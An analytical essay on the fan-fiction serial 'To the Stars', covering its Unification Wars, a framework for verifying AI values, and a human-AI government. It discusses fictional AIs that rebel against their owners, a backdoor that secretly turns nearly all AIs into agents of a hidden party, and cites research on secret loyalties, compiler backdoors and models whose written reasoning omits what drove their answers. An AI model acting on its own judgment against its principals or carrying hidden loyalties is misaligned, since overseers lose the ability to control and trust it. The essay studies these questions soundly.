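# The Unification Wars and the origin of AI governance in Hieronym's "To the Stars"

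## The story and the wars that united its Earth

*To the Stars* is a long, unfinished science-fiction serial that the pseudonymous author Hieronym began posting in September 2011. It is a fan-fiction sequel to the Japanese animated series *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* and appears on FanFiction.net and Archive of Our Own. Its main events take place in the second half of the 25th century, when a single government of humans and AIs, known as Governance, rules Earth. Governance emerged from the Unification Wars, which killed about half of humanity some two centuries earlier.

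Fanlore's *To the Stars (PMMM story)*, a fan-work wiki entry, dates the start of the serial to 24 September 2011 and lists it as in progress. The entry's latest dated word count is 806,316, from a July 2021 Anime News Network article by Kim Morrissy. The story is slow-paced and very detailed, and its first 100,000 words cover a single day, according to TV Tropes' *To the Stars*, a reader-written catalogue of its plot devices.

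As in the anime, aliens called Incubators offer certain girls one wish each. In exchange, the girl's soul passes into a gem, she gains magical powers, and she must fight demons to win the "grief cubes" that keep the gem from darkening. Magical girls need not age, so several characters from the anime are still alive four hundred years later. They founded the Mahou Shoujo Youkai, or MSY, which grew from a local aid group and delivery service into a secret worldwide organisation. It gave up its secrecy about twenty years before the main plot, when other aliens with far better weapons attacked the human colonies and the magical girls came forward to fight them. Ryouko Shizuki, the fourteen-year-old protagonist, makes her own wish during that war, asking to leave Earth and find her place in the universe.

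### How the history reaches the reader

The Unification Wars happen offstage, and readers learn about them in pieces. Chapters open with one or two short texts, many of them invented textbooks, memos and manuals. Chapter 1 opens with guidelines forbidding schoolteachers to tell pupils more about the Incubators than the curriculum allows, and an economic-planning AI's recommendation to cut household allocations. The invented writers of these documents are often officials, whose positions give them reasons to present things in a certain way.

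The story also conveys its history through what characters know. Ryouko has learnt at school that human history was an escape from hunger and want, and that it has now reached its end, with a perfect society under construction. The lesson, as she recalls it, doesn't mention the wars. Older characters have first-hand memories of them, since Mami and Kyouko, two of the magical girls from the anime, had already lived for generations when the fighting began. Each volume also has an interlude outside the main plot. The first follows one of Ryouko's ancestors, an inspector at the end of the 21st century, before the wars.

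Most of this account comes from the winning side. Governance, which descends from the victors, decides what schools teach. Most of the MSY also backed the victors, so the long-lived eyewitnesses among the main characters are unlikely to give the losers' version.

The outline of the wars, from their causes to the reasons for the victory, is also filtered through readers' summaries, since it rests on short TV Tropes entries that leave a good deal out and seldom name the chapter behind a claim. The victors' plans for the peace are better supported, because *governance ideology*, alicemaz's essay on the story's politics, quotes a long passage of Hieronym's text about them.

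### From automation to war

The trouble began when AIs built on the discoveries of a researcher named Volokhov sped up the replacement of human labour until machines did nearly all of it. According to TV Tropes, Earth had split by the 2100s into a very rich elite, the hyperclass, and a very poor lower class. The contributors don't explain how automation led to this split, but presumably income went to whoever owned the machines, and people who had lived by selling their labour could no longer do so.

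The hyperclass did not work either, and the same contributors list it as a dark and extreme case of the idle rich. Ownership, not work, therefore separated the classes, since hardly anyone in either class did anything the economy needed.

When the poor lost their jobs, they also lost their leverage over the rich. Workers can strike, and customers can spend their money elsewhere, but people with neither a job nor an income can do very little to hurt those above them. This too is an inference, though the dispute that then divided the world's elites supports it. They disagreed about whether the rich should keep giving the poor enough to live on, not about wages. The majority had come to depend on charity whose terms others set.

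In some countries the hyperclass came to believe that giving relief to the poor was morally wrong and that refusing it was a duty. These countries formed the Freedom Alliance. The United Front was formed by countries where the hyperclass also thought itself morally superior to the poor but still helped them survive. TV Tropes lists the hyperclass under social Darwinism, the view that the strong and the weak each deserve their place.

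War began when the Freedom Alliance exterminated whole sections of the population of St Petersburg for complaining about their living conditions.

This chain explains why the people of St Petersburg were helpless, since their rulers lost nothing by killing them, but it does much less to explain why the United Front's elite behaved differently. That elite had the same machines and presumably just as little need of its poor, yet it kept them alive and ended up at war with those who would not. Something other than economic dependence must have held it back, perhaps conscience or fear of revolt, but the summary doesn't include the reason. So even within the story, automation left the majority at the mercy of the owners without determining what the owners would do.

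Hieronym's account closely resembles the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), a paper about real AI by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on humans to work, pay taxes and take part, and that this dependence will weaken as AI takes over those roles. The two accounts agree up to that point, but the paper describes a slow loss of influence that requires no villain or seizure of power and could eventually reach the wealthy too. In Hieronym's version, an identifiable human elite stays in charge and chooses to kill, and the result is open war. A group of the story's AIs also turned against the elite that owned them, which the paper's argument does not require.

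### The fighting and its outcome

The summary gives no exact dates for the wars, but it places the divided Earth in the 2100s and describes Governance as the product of 200 years of reform, which puts the fighting in the 22nd or 23rd century.

Both blocs were coalitions of states with a hyperclass of their own, so the conflict was not a rising of the poor against the rich. Despite the Alliance's name, its leaders cared little for the freedoms of the masses. The United Front started from the position that the poor should not be left to die, which was more modest than a demand for equality. Its plans for the peace were certainly much larger, but it is unclear whether its aims grew during the war.

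Both sides did things that would have been unthinkable before the war and came to accept them as part of the war effort. TV Tropes contributors rank the Freedom Alliance as the worse offender and say that it abused genetic engineering as a weapon, but they do not describe the weapons or their effects. The ranking calls for some caution because of where the story's history comes from, although the massacre at St Petersburg and the AIs who changed sides in horror both support it.

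Each side also modified its entire population to survive the conditions of the war, a measure neither would have considered in peacetime. Longevity researchers later found that these modifications had an unplanned benefit, as they had already given human bodies practically all the machinery needed to stop ageing. In the main story adults no longer age past about thirty, and Ryouko's father looks no older than that, although he is well over a hundred.

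By the end of the wars, about half of humanity was dead and the ecosystem was close to collapse. People in the 25th century still drink irradiated wine from the war years, trusting the machines in their blood to deal with the radiation. Wartime interrogators tried questioning prisoners inside artificial dreams, with no real success. Religion mattered a good deal in the years just before and after the fighting, though it hardly matters to most people in the story's present.

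At the start of this period, the MSY was an immensely rich secret society, possibly the most powerful organisation on the planet. It ran several giant corporations and did a great deal of research in secret. Wealth had affected its members too, and some magical girls lived much like the hyperclass, but most of the MSY sided with the United Front.

TV Tropes describes a minority of magical girls who wanted instead to divide humanity into castes. The entry aligns them with "FE", an abbreviation it does not explain and which may be a slip for the Freedom Alliance. These magical girls would be at the top, followed by a pampered elite together with girls who might one day make a wish, and then the majority, who would do menial work. At the bottom would be a group of people whose suffering would breed demons, presumably because magical girls live on what they take from demons and a steady supply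 of misery would keep them alive. The menial work is harder to explain, since machines could do nearly all of it. It looks more like a way of keeping people in their place than a way of producing goods.

The United Front won, and the contributors give three reasons: it had the stronger economy, AIs deserted the Alliance at the first opportunity, and most of the MSY was on its side. They do not describe a decisive battle or a surrender, or say how much each reason mattered. Since the MSY stayed hidden until the alien war, its support must have been missing from public histories for most of the time since the Unification Wars.

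### Why the victors wanted one government

According to TV Tropes, the victors wanted a single government because a war needs at least two parties. They resolved that no second party should ever exist, which would make war between states impossible. Civil war remained a danger, and they meant to prevent it by keeping the population content and loyal.

According to the passage of Hieronym's text that alicemaz reproduces, the United Front's directors hoped that people would be grateful to whoever rebuilt the world, and they intended to use this gratitude to establish their ideology and successor government for good. To earn it, they promised everyday improvements, such as streets without congestion and an end to crime, and research programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Project Eden was to end ageing, Project Janus to find a way of travelling faster than light, and Project Icarus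 to collect so much solar power from orbit that energy would be free. The general aim was "Eudaimonia on Earth", from the Greek word for a flourishing life.

The Council that led the Front wanted the government to be "provably aligned with the populace's interests", a phrase that draws on the story's methods for verifying what an AI values. The Council also wanted it to be indivisible and "so amorphous as to be unassailable". It would have no ruler, "no personality, no princeps", *princeps* being the title that Augustus used as the first Roman emperor. A rebel cannot easily overthrow a government that has no leader to remove and no separable part to capture. The same features would protect it against a coup by one of its own members and against citizens with a good reason to want it gone.

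The passage's unnamed narrator calls the promises grandiose and says openly that the victors wanted to stay in power permanently. A devoted official historian would probably have omitted or softened that, so the passage does not read like plain propaganda. The directors' benevolence and self-interest are hard to separate, since they set out to make people's lives much better and expected to hold power forever in return.

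The reasoning held up on Earth, where the long peace lasted. Space was more difficult, because a distant colony with its own economy and rulers can become the second party that the victors had wanted to rule out. According to TV Tropes, Governance took over a few small, privately funded colonies because of their questionable practices. It also faced the possibility that the larger colonies would refuse to merge fully with Earth's government, but the alien attack pushed that question aside before it was resolved.

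Victory also did not restore the bargaining power that ordinary people had lost to automation. In the first chapter of *To the Stars*, productive work on Earth is voluntary, and most citizens live on a government income paid in units called Allocs. They live comfortably, an enormous change from the hyperclass years, but they still depend on decisions that others make. The chapter opens with a memo in which a planning AI recommends cutting everyone's allocation because the war needs the resources. It predicts that civic unrest "will remain nominal". The responsible committee agrees unanimously, and Ryouko's grandfather complains about the cut at breakfast. The war is for survival, and nobody in the scene is in danger of starving. But the people at breakfast have no more power to force a different decision than the poor of the 2100s had, and they rely on the humans and AIs in charge to want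 what is good for them.

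## How the story's AIs came to be trusted, and how that trust was broken

People in the story's 25th century have reason to believe that the AIs in charge want what is good for them, because engineers can build human morals into a machine and then check that they are there. The method comes from Volokhov, whose research also led to the automation that divided pre-war Earth. Nearly every AI in the story depends on this method.

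### From the Pretoria Scandal to Volokhov's equations

AIs were not always so dependable. TV Tropes mentions the "Pretoria Scandal", in which a rogue AI caused casualties before Volokhov's discovery, but gives no details of the AI or its victims. The word "scandal" suggests someone was to blame or tried to hide what happened, but that is only a guess.

Volokhov then found a set of equations that made the Trusted Computing Framework possible. According to the same contributors, the framework lets engineers hard-wire "human morals and sensibilities" into an AI and verify the result, so that it will not turn against humanity. Without verification, engineers could try to give an AI good values but would have to wait to find out whether they had succeeded, which is presumably how Pretoria happened.

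The safety of Volokhov's AIs probably helped automation spread, since few owners would hand a factory or a hospital to a machine that might kill people. If so, the work that ended accidents like Pretoria also helped put most of humanity out of a job. An AI with excellent morals can still make its owner rich at everyone else's expense, at least until the owner orders something those morals forbid.

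By Ryouko's time, people trust machines with their bodies as well as their economy. In the first chapter, demons chase Ryouko and her friend Simona through an industrial district, and a safety program in Ryouko's implants asks her permission to take emergency measures. It strengthens her legs and lungs, floods her brain with mood-altering drugs and marks out an escape route. When the demons surround the two girls, the program apologises and tells Ryouko that it can no longer ensure her survival, but that she could get Simona to the elevator by sacrificing her own life. She decides to do it, and only Mami's arrival saves her. Once the drugs wear off, she doesn't know whether she could have made the same choice without them.

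The program's advice was honest, and a decent human adviser might have given it too, but the program was also controlling the brain chemistry of the person it advised. A society that puts such a program in every civilian's head must trust its machines a great deal, though it is unclear whether this one runs on Volokhov's framework.

### What such a guarantee would need

TV Tropes describes what the equations achieve but not how they work. A real guarantee of this kind would have to meet four conditions, whatever mathematics it used.

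1. **A formal statement of the values.** Nobody can prove that a machine is "good" until someone has defined a property, here called M, so exactly that any possible behaviour either satisfies it or does not. People disagree about morals, and a definition with a gap in it would approve an AI that satisfies M and still does harm.
2. **A proof that the system has them.** The proof has to cover every situation the AI could meet. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and an AI that recognised a test could behave well just for its duration.
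3. **A proof that they survive learning.** An AI that learns is no longer quite the machine that the engineers checked. They would have to show that M holds at the start and that, if M holds before any step of learning, it also holds after that step. By induction, M then holds forever. The proof must allow for anything the AI might experience, including lessons that an enemy has designed to corrupt it.
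4. **A checker that people can trust.** A flawed or dishonest checker can approve a false proof. Someone also has to make sure that the AI in use is the one that passed the check.

The story has a good example of a gap in a definition, though it concerns humans. Nanomachines in every human body freeze the muscles of anyone who tries to use violence against another person. TV Tropes' *Characters / To the Stars* describes the parents of Asami, another young magical girl, as heavy drinkers who argued constantly but could not hit anyone. Her father regularly took her on drinking tours of the city's bars before she was fourteen. The nanomachines worked as designed, but a ban on violence covers much less than a ban on harming the child. They also didn't change what the parents wanted to do. Volokhov's framework is more ambitious because it is meant to give an AI good values, not just block a list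 of bad acts.

### The AIs that changed sides

During the Unification Wars, the atrocities of the Freedom Alliance's hyperclass so horrified a group of the Alliance's AIs that, according to TV Tropes, they "rebelled against their programming" and defected to the United Front.

It is unclear whether these AIs used Volokhov's framework. Volokhov AIs had automated the economy before the wars, so the Alliance's machines probably drew on the same research. But the talk of rebellion is hard to reconcile with a framework that builds morals into the programming. If the defectors had such morals, they were following their deepest programming when they left, and the Alliance's orders conflicted with it. The Alliance may have added a requirement to obey on top of those morals, which failed under strain. Or it may have built AIs without the framework, and they came to be horrified in some other way,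 as people do. In that case the defection was lucky, and Volokhov deserves no credit for it.

Either way, it shows the trouble with designing an AI only to obey. Such an AI will serve any owner, including one who wants to exterminate part of a city. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) makes a similar argument about real AI. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could replace them and was loyal to a few leaders would remove that check. The Alliance's elite no longer needed human workers, and with obedient machines it might not have needed human soldiers either. Its AIs restored the check by deserting, as human troops might have done.

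However, an AI that acts on its own values can also refuse a decent and lawful owner. The United Front's new AI allies had already rejected one set of masters and could in principle reject the Front too. The Front committed wartime excesses of its own, yet TV Tropes mentions no AIs that deserted it. Perhaps the Front behaved better than its enemies, or the victors' histories left such cases out.

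A more cautious design might let an AI refuse an order but not join the enemy. That would have kept the Alliance's AIs out of the massacres, but it would also have deprived the Front of one of the three advantages that TV Tropes credits for its victory. How much freedom to give an AI depends on how likely its values are to be right, compared with its owner's. That comparison was easy for the Alliance's AIs because their owners were murderous. It would be much harder with an ordinary government and an AI whose definition of morality had a small, unnoticed gap.

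### Minds that nobody planned

Centuries later, some soldiers carry a Spinal Node Tactical Adviser 2.0, an implant that grows its own brain from the host's stem cells. Nobody intended this second version to be sentient, but it was. TV Tropes contributors think the cause was probably a new iteration of Volokhov's framework.

Ryouko's implant is called Clarisse, after a famous magical girl. Clarisse speaks in Ryouko's own voice, develops a dry sense of humour and wonders whether she has a soul. In chapter 41, Clarisse seems to have died when Ryouko lost her body, and no backup was known to exist. Chapter 45 reveals that Ryouko's soul gem had preserved Clarisse and that Clarisse does have a soul.

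Clarisse's makers set out to make a piece of equipment and did not foresee that they would make a person, though nothing in this account makes her dangerous or disloyal. Her makers could hardly have been unaware of this kind of moral problem, since the military grows spare bodies for magical girls at the front and deliberately keeps them non-sentient to avoid it.

The surprise also weakens the case for trusting the framework. Engineers who cannot tell whether a new version will produce a mind do not fully understand what they are building, so their confidence about what that mind will want deserves less weight. Clarisse's morals may still be as sound as the theory predicts, because engineers can verify an AI's values without knowing whether it is conscious.

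### "Only computers don't make mistakes like that"

In the first chapter, magical girls at the front are already dying because of grief cube shortages that nobody can explain. They need regular supplies of the cubes, and the MSY has handed part of the logistics to the government as an emergency measure. Some members suspected favouritism, so the Cult of Hope, a religion that Kyouko founded, collected data for an audit. It found that, very rarely, a front-line squad has far too few cubes, usually with no time left to fix the problem. The shortages seem random, and no squad has had more than one.

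Mami thinks it is a computer problem. "Only computers don't make mistakes like that," Kyouko replies. "Not anymore." She has had some girls examine the systems in secret, and as far as they can tell everything works perfectly. Mami still thinks it could be a mistake. Kyouko adds that wounded girls who should have survived, and others sent home after breakdowns, are never seen again. Her statisticians find the numbers strange. She suspects that people may be botching the treatment of the wounded or practising "efficient resource allocation".

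Kyouko's trust in the computers is reasonable, and it rightly makes her doubt that the shortages are accidents. But a computer that never makes mistakes will carry out a saboteur's instructions as accurately as anyone else's. Because she trusts the computers and an inspection found nothing wrong, she suspects people and is less likely to consider that someone has altered the machines. If computers were less reliable in her world, the same shortages might have led to a long, suspicious search of the supply system.

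The lack of repeat victims could suggest that somebody was choosing the targets, depending on the number of squads and shortages, which the chapter doesn't give. If shortages struck *k* times at random among *N* squads, the expected number of pairs of shortages hitting the same squad would be *k*(*k* − 1)/(2*N*). With 10,000 squads and 50 shortages, that is about 0.1, so a lack of repeats would be expected by chance. With 500 shortages it is about 12, so a complete lack of repeats would be very unlikely by chance.

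Later chapters make sabotage more plausible. According to TV Tropes, a supposedly friendly combat drone tries to assassinate Kyouko, and in chapter 42 Mami finds signs that someone may have faked the recent mysterious deaths. The characters also discover that an unknown party compromised the Trusted Computing Framework long ago and can turn nearly all existing AIs into its agents. Linking the compromise to the missing grief cubes is an inference that TV Tropes does not make, but it would explain why the inspection found nothing.

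The discovery affects almost everyone with power. Starships carry sentient AIs, and senior commanders have AI aides, one of which is implanted in a general's abdomen. In the passages of Hieronym's text that alicemaz quotes, each human official at the core of Governance has an AI partner that watches for signs of corruption. Whoever controls the framework could therefore control the AIs that are supposed to catch conspirators. It is unclear how many AIs the unknown party has used.

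### Trusting trust

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a small, real-world version of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which humans can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords.

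Anyone who read the altered compiler's source code would notice the trick, so Thompson added a second one. Whenever the compiler translated a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted both tricks into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. Programmers could read every line, find nothing wrong, rebuild everything from scratch and still end up with the secret password.

Kyouko's inspectors may have been in the same position. The chapter doesn't describe their tools, but if those tools relied on the compromised framework, they could have reported that all was well whatever the computers were doing. A corrupted checker could also approve corrupted new AIs, which might then help to build their successors. *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses a similar danger called secret loyalties, in which an AI serves a hidden master while appearing to serve everyone.

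David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) proposes a defence for programmers, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source code using a second, independent compiler, and then compare the results. This works because an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted both compilers in the same way. The story's AIs all rest on one framework, so there may be nothing independent to compare it with. Governance seems to have taken no precaution against this risk in its AIs, although it guards against a similar one in its colonies. As alicemaz explains, it restricts interstellar travel and communication to preserve the colonies' different cultures, because it fears that humanity became less robust when Earth turned into a monoculture.

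The Volokhov Criterion requires heavily enhanced human officials to show regularly that they are still sane, functioning people without any link to the network. If the framework is the source of an AI's values, the AI has no comparable self independent of it.

The compromise also casts some doubt on why the AIs defected during the war. TV Tropes gives no date for the compromise, and AIs following a secret order to change sides would have looked much the same from outside as AIs acting on conscience. There is no sign that Hieronym intends this reading, but the characters could not rule it out just by watching how the AIs behaved.

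### How far real verification has got

Engineers can already prove useful things about ordinary software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that the core program of a small operating system behaves as its formal specification requires. The proof assumes that the compiler works correctly, so it does not rule out Thompson's trick.

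If its assumptions hold, the proof provides a guarantee that no amount of testing could match. But it relies on an exact definition of the operating system's duties, and human morality has no such definition. The proof also applies only to a fixed program, not to one that keeps learning.

Modern AI models are much harder to verify. Their behaviour comes from enormous numbers of learned parameters, which no programmer wrote and no one can read like source code. Researchers can identify some of the mechanisms inside these models, but they cannot fully explain how any large model reaches its answers. They can look for warning signs, but they cannot prove that a model has no bad values.

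Engineers could therefore prove that the software running a model is free of certain bugs and still not know what the model will do. In Hieronym's story, people solved the problem of defining and installing good values, then lost control of the framework that was supposed to guarantee them. Real engineers, in nearly the opposite position, know a good deal about building trustworthy proof checkers, which can be small enough for several teams to write their own versions and compare the results. But they do not yet have the definition of human morals or the understanding of neural networks needed to give those checkers the proof that Volokhov's framework is supposed to provide.

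## How humans and AIs share power after the wars

The AIs that defected during the Unification Wars joined a coalition under a wartime Council. By the 25th century, AIs hold a formal share of power in the government that descends from it. The in-world description of Governance that alicemaz quotes covers the finished system in detail but omits who designed it, when it was founded, and when the first AI members joined, so the transition must largely be inferred. The United Front's leaders were already called directors, so the Directorate at the top of Governance may descend from them. TV Tropes mentions 200 years of reform, which also suggests that the system grew in stages.

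A military lesson of the wars may have shaped the design of the government, which the victors wanted to have no single ruler. In chapter 12, Ryouko's tactical computer teaches her that neither side in the Unification Wars could hide its weaknesses, because every soldier knew so much about the battlefield, and that attacking command and communications does far more damage than destroying equipment. The army of Ryouko's time therefore spreads authority widely and passes it on automatically when officers die, and it has kept working after losing more than 60 percent of its command structure. Command AIs decide who receives which information, and senior officers oversee them. When the machines have too little evidence for a clear answer, someone with authority still has to choose.

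### The founding compromise

Before the wars, many political thinkers wanted a "Utilitarian AI Technocracy", in which AIs would rule directly. The AIs would estimate how each possible decision would change each person's welfare, add up the changes, and choose the decision with the largest total.

The founders rejected this method but designed Governance to come "as close as mathematically possible" to the technocracy's decisions through "radically different internal mechanics". It is formally called an "AI‐mediated Human‐interpretable Abstracted Democracy", which means, roughly, that AIs help run it, people can understand how it works, and citizens take part through others who argue for their interests.

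The compromise offers little to anyone who fears what a technocracy would decide. If maximizing total utility requires ruining a village to make millions of people slightly better off, a system that closely imitates this will usually ruin the village too, unless one of the few Core Rights forbids it. alicemaz praises Governance for putting human values ahead of a heartless utility function, but this describes its procedure better than its outcomes.

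The procedure could still matter a great deal. A technocracy's decision is only as good as its estimates of welfare, and an error in one estimate could easily go unnoticed among billions. An advocate who knows the villagers has a reason to look for that error and a chance to object before the decision takes effect.

### From a city's physicists to the Directorate

In "To the Stars", Governance assigns the interests of its human and sentient AI citizens to Representatives. Each argues as strongly as possible for one topic, which can be as narrow as "Particle Physicists of Mitakihara City" or as broad as "Science and Technology". Nearly 47 percent of Representatives are human, so AIs hold a narrow majority. The humans keep up by extensively modifying their brains and handing memories and minor mental tasks to the computing grid. They can attend several meetings at once while eating a meal.

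Representatives can merge, directly or through an advisory AI, into a super-Representative with a wider topic. Super-Representatives can merge in turn, all the way up to the Directorate. Most Representatives belong to several larger ones, so the structure is a network rather than a pyramid. The physicists of Mitakihara might be part of one super-Representative for science and another for their city, so their interests could reach the Directorate by more than one route.

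alicemaz calls this "fractal representation" and prefers it to a system in which citizens vote on everything. Greater public involvement in the details of policy, on this view, only makes it harder for a government to act. Specialists should do the work, and the public's interests should guide them. The essay also considers merging essential, because a single mind that holds several interests can trade them off where separate advocates might deadlock.

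Committees of Representatives make nearly all important decisions. Some committees are permanent, such as the Central Economic Committee, and others are formed for a single issue. Special supervisory committees, advised by specialist AIs, decide which committee handles an issue and who sits on it.

The Directorate is sovereign, and only the Core Rights limit it in normal times. It creates or appoints Representatives and retires them, on the advice of the Machine for Allocation of Representation (MAR). The system is partly circular, because Representatives merge to form the Directorate, which decides which Representatives exist. A group without an advocate would need the Directorate to notice and provide one.

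Meetings take place in virtual reality, usually as fast as the computers allow. Governance uses an estimated 31 percent of Earth's computing power, which lets it act very quickly despite all the arguing. Cities and smaller areas have a simpler system, the Bureaucracy, in which government employees work with low-level sentient AIs and partly sentient machines.

### Who gets a seat

The supervisory committees choose members by calculating the "marginal utility" of a decision for each Representative's constituents, meaning how much the decision would raise or lower their welfare. The in-world author calls the exact process too involved to discuss, but a small invented example shows how it might work.

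Suppose Governance is considering a solar field outside a city, and the committee has three seats. The figures are in arbitrary units of welfare.

| Representative | Constituents | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City households | 2,000,000 | +0.01 | +20,000 |
| Residents of the site | 500 | −20 | −10,000 |
| Particle physicists | 3,000 | +2 | +6,000 |
| Amateur astronomers | 40,000 | −0.05 | −2,000 |

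If seats go to the groups with the largest total changes, whether gains or losses, the households, residents and physicists get them. Two of these three groups gain from the field, so it would be approved if each group voted in its own interest. The technocracy would also approve it, since the total change across all four groups is +14,000.

If seats go instead to the groups with the largest change per person, the astronomers replace the households. The committee would then vote two to one against the field, even though nobody's gains or losses have changed. It is unclear from the in-world description which measure Governance uses.

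Small losses can also go uncounted when they are spread across many groups. Imagine ten more groups that would each lose 1,500 units. Under the rule based on total change, none of them would get a seat, and the committee would still approve the field even though the overall total would now be −1,000. If the ten groups merged under one super-Representative, their combined stake of 15,000 would be enough to take the physicists' seat, and the new committee would vote against the field, as the technocracy would.

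The example also shows a problem with the whole design. Anyone with the last column of the table can add it up and find the technocracy's answer before the meeting starts. Governance needs much of the technocracy's calculation just to decide who should attend.

The debate would still be useful if the first estimates were rough. Rough estimates might still identify the people with the most at stake, whose Representatives could then correct the numbers. If the residents' advocate showed that losing their homes would harm them by 50 units each instead of 20, the total for the original four groups would fall from +14,000 to −1,000, and the right decision would change.

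### The cut in household allocations

The allocation cut in the first chapter is a much larger decision. It was planned by an AI called PAL, the Production and Allocation Machine. PAL receives new military requirements from MAISL, apparently another AI, and projects that production will soon fall short of demand. The cuts would apparently fall hardest on people who do the least voluntary work, and some goods that had been free would start to cost Allocs. PAL has also consulted CHAI, presumably a third AI, about the effect on morale and the risk of unrest. The CEC, probably the Central Economic Committee, adopts the plan unanimously "under expedited procedures".

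The unanimous vote is odd for a committee of advocates. Later in the chapter, Ryouko reflects that shrinking basic allocations and rising pay for useful work are making people reconsider lives devoted to archaeology or the tea ceremony. A Representative for tea ceremony specialists, if there is one, would have had an obvious reason to object.

The war may explain the vote, since even a group's fierce advocate should support the cut if defeat would harm every group far more. But broad super-Representatives might have settled the conflicts internally before they voted, or the expedited procedures might have left too little time for opposition. The chapter includes the recommendation and the result but not the meeting, so the vote is weak evidence that the committee examined the plan properly. By the time it voted, AIs had estimated the shortage, chosen the remedy and predicted the public's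 reaction.

### Whether citizens can follow their government

According to the in-world description, an interested citizen can look up the virtual meeting behind "each and every decision made by the government". The members give presentations, discuss, argue and occasionally get into virtual fistfights. Governance makes decisions more slowly to keep this format, which alicemaz compares to a programmer devoting some of a faster computer's power to making it more pleasant to use.

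Nobody could watch all the recordings. The description gives no speed for the meetings, but if, for illustration, they ran a thousand times faster than normal life, one committee in constant session would produce 24,000 hours of recordings a day. A citizen watching eight hours a day would need more than eight years to watch one day's recordings. Any large speed-up would have a similar effect.

Citizens could check their government by watching only a random sample of its meetings. If 1 percent of meetings contained visible misconduct, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those, however many meetings the government held. People on Earth have plenty of free time, and some could make this a hobby.

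A sample includes only what is visible, and when Representatives merge, they may settle a conflict of interests inside a single mind, where there are no speeches to record. Merging, which alicemaz values for preventing deadlock, could therefore hide the hardest choices. The promise of a meeting for every decision is also hard to reconcile with the city-level Bureaucracy, which does not work through these committees.

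Secrecy further reduces citizens' power. Chapter 14 opens with an excerpt from an in-world history of the powerful families inside the MSY, including complaints that the organisation is less democratic than it claims. The whole excerpt is marked as withheld from readers without security clearance. alicemaz notes that Governance also secretly breaks its own limits on altering the human body because of the war. TV Tropes describes a documentary that exaggerates both the danger during the evacuation of the Lei Fang colony and the military's help. The propaganda dates from when Governance wanted an excuse to build up its space fleet, probably to control the colonies. Citizens can hardly judge a recorded debate about the fleet if the events behind it did not happen as described.

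Even people with access to secret records struggle to establish what happened. In chapter 14, Mami finds that squads with grief cube shortages received far fewer cubes than the official records list. Yuma, who represents the MSY's interests in government, examines surveillance footage from the area where someone may have tried to kill Ryouko. She finds no sign of tampering but is sure the footage was altered. If a skilled enemy can alter surveillance footage without leaving a trace, recordings of committee meetings may be vulnerable too.

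An accurate recording would still leave open whether the debate caused the decision. Governance's results are supposed to match the technocracy's, so an AI could work out the answer in advance and the committee could act out a debate that leads to it. The results could also match because the founders may have designed committees whose debates tend to reach the technocracy's answer without anyone calculating it separately, in which case the debates would really produce the decisions. The phrase "radically different internal mechanics" supports this second reading, while the welfare calculations behind the seating make it easier to imagine that the debates are staged.

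An experiment could help to tell a real debate from a staged one. Someone could run copies of the same meeting, give the members different evidence in each, and check whether the decision changes when the arguments do. Removing one good speech would be a poorer test, because another member might make the same point. Watching the original recording would not be enough, since the two kinds of debate could look identical.

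Researchers face a similar problem with AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed something that affected the answer. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Governance's Representatives know that citizens can watch them, which could make them more honest or just more careful about what they say aloud.

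### Three aims and a mixed result

The in-world description gives the system three aims: to have the benefits of democracy without its drawbacks, to bring the interests and power of AIs into human society without conflict or favouritism, and to work in ways that people can understand whenever possible. It describes the system's success as "mixed", and the passage that alicemaz quotes ends there without explaining which aims fell short.

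Representatives are split almost equally between humans and AIs, which suggests some success in sharing power, but it is hard to tell from this alone who has more influence. AIs prepare much of the information that committees use and watch their human colleagues for corruption, but the Trusted Computing Framework, which is meant to keep the AIs honest, is compromised.

Part of the democratic aim is to avoid the "outsized influence" of charismatic people and special interests. The MSY is a clear exception. Mami became a field marshal because the MSY demanded representation in the military, and she admits she did not climb the ranks. The lesson in chapter 12 also describes the decision to make magical girls officers as politically motivated but wise.

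Governance also wants citizens to feel empowered and stay peaceful. In the one household the first chapter shows, the allocation cut causes only some swearing at breakfast, but there is little sign that anyone feels empowered. Ryouko's grandfather plans to join the military the following week because he cannot be happy on Earth, and Ryouko, who feels useless there, thinks she might follow him in a hundred years.

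## Whether the government has a right to rule

A government can claim a right to rule because it serves people well, which political scientists often call output legitimacy, or because people authorised it and can remove it, which they often call input legitimacy. A government can have either without the other, as when a kind conqueror feeds everyone without asking their permission or an elected government ruins its country.

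Governance has a much stronger claim to rule from its results than from its procedure. Its founders planned it that way because they hoped to stay in power through people's gratitude for those results. Hieronym writes in the summary at the head of the serial that Governance wants to turn Earth into a utopia, but "the shadows of utopia hide many secrets".

### What Governance offers

The long peace on Earth is the government's best result. After a war that killed half of humanity, many survivors would probably have accepted almost any government that prevented another war. But the peace doesn't prove that only this government could have kept it. The victors prevented war by leaving no rival government, which also meant that citizens had no other government to turn to.

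Material abundance supports the same kind of claim, which weakens when goods run short, as they have begun to during the war. In the first chapter, every citizen attends a "Mandatory Session" on basic science and manufacturing, in case the fighting forces a return to a scarcity economy. Families' Allocs would then depend on their productivity, and work would no longer really be voluntary. A government that relies on gratitude needs another source of loyalty in bad times, and the alien threat currently provides one.

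Representing every interest also justifies the government mostly by its results, though it looks like a procedural ground. The in-world description that alicemaz quotes calls direct voting a "suboptimal signaling mechanism". If a vote is only a message about what people want, a system that calculates everyone's welfare may well measure their wishes more accurately. But voters can also dismiss a government that understands their wishes perfectly and ignores them. Citizens of Governance can't, because the Directorate appoints and retires their Representatives. They get a hearing and, in principle, a recording of it, which has some procedural value but falls well short of control.

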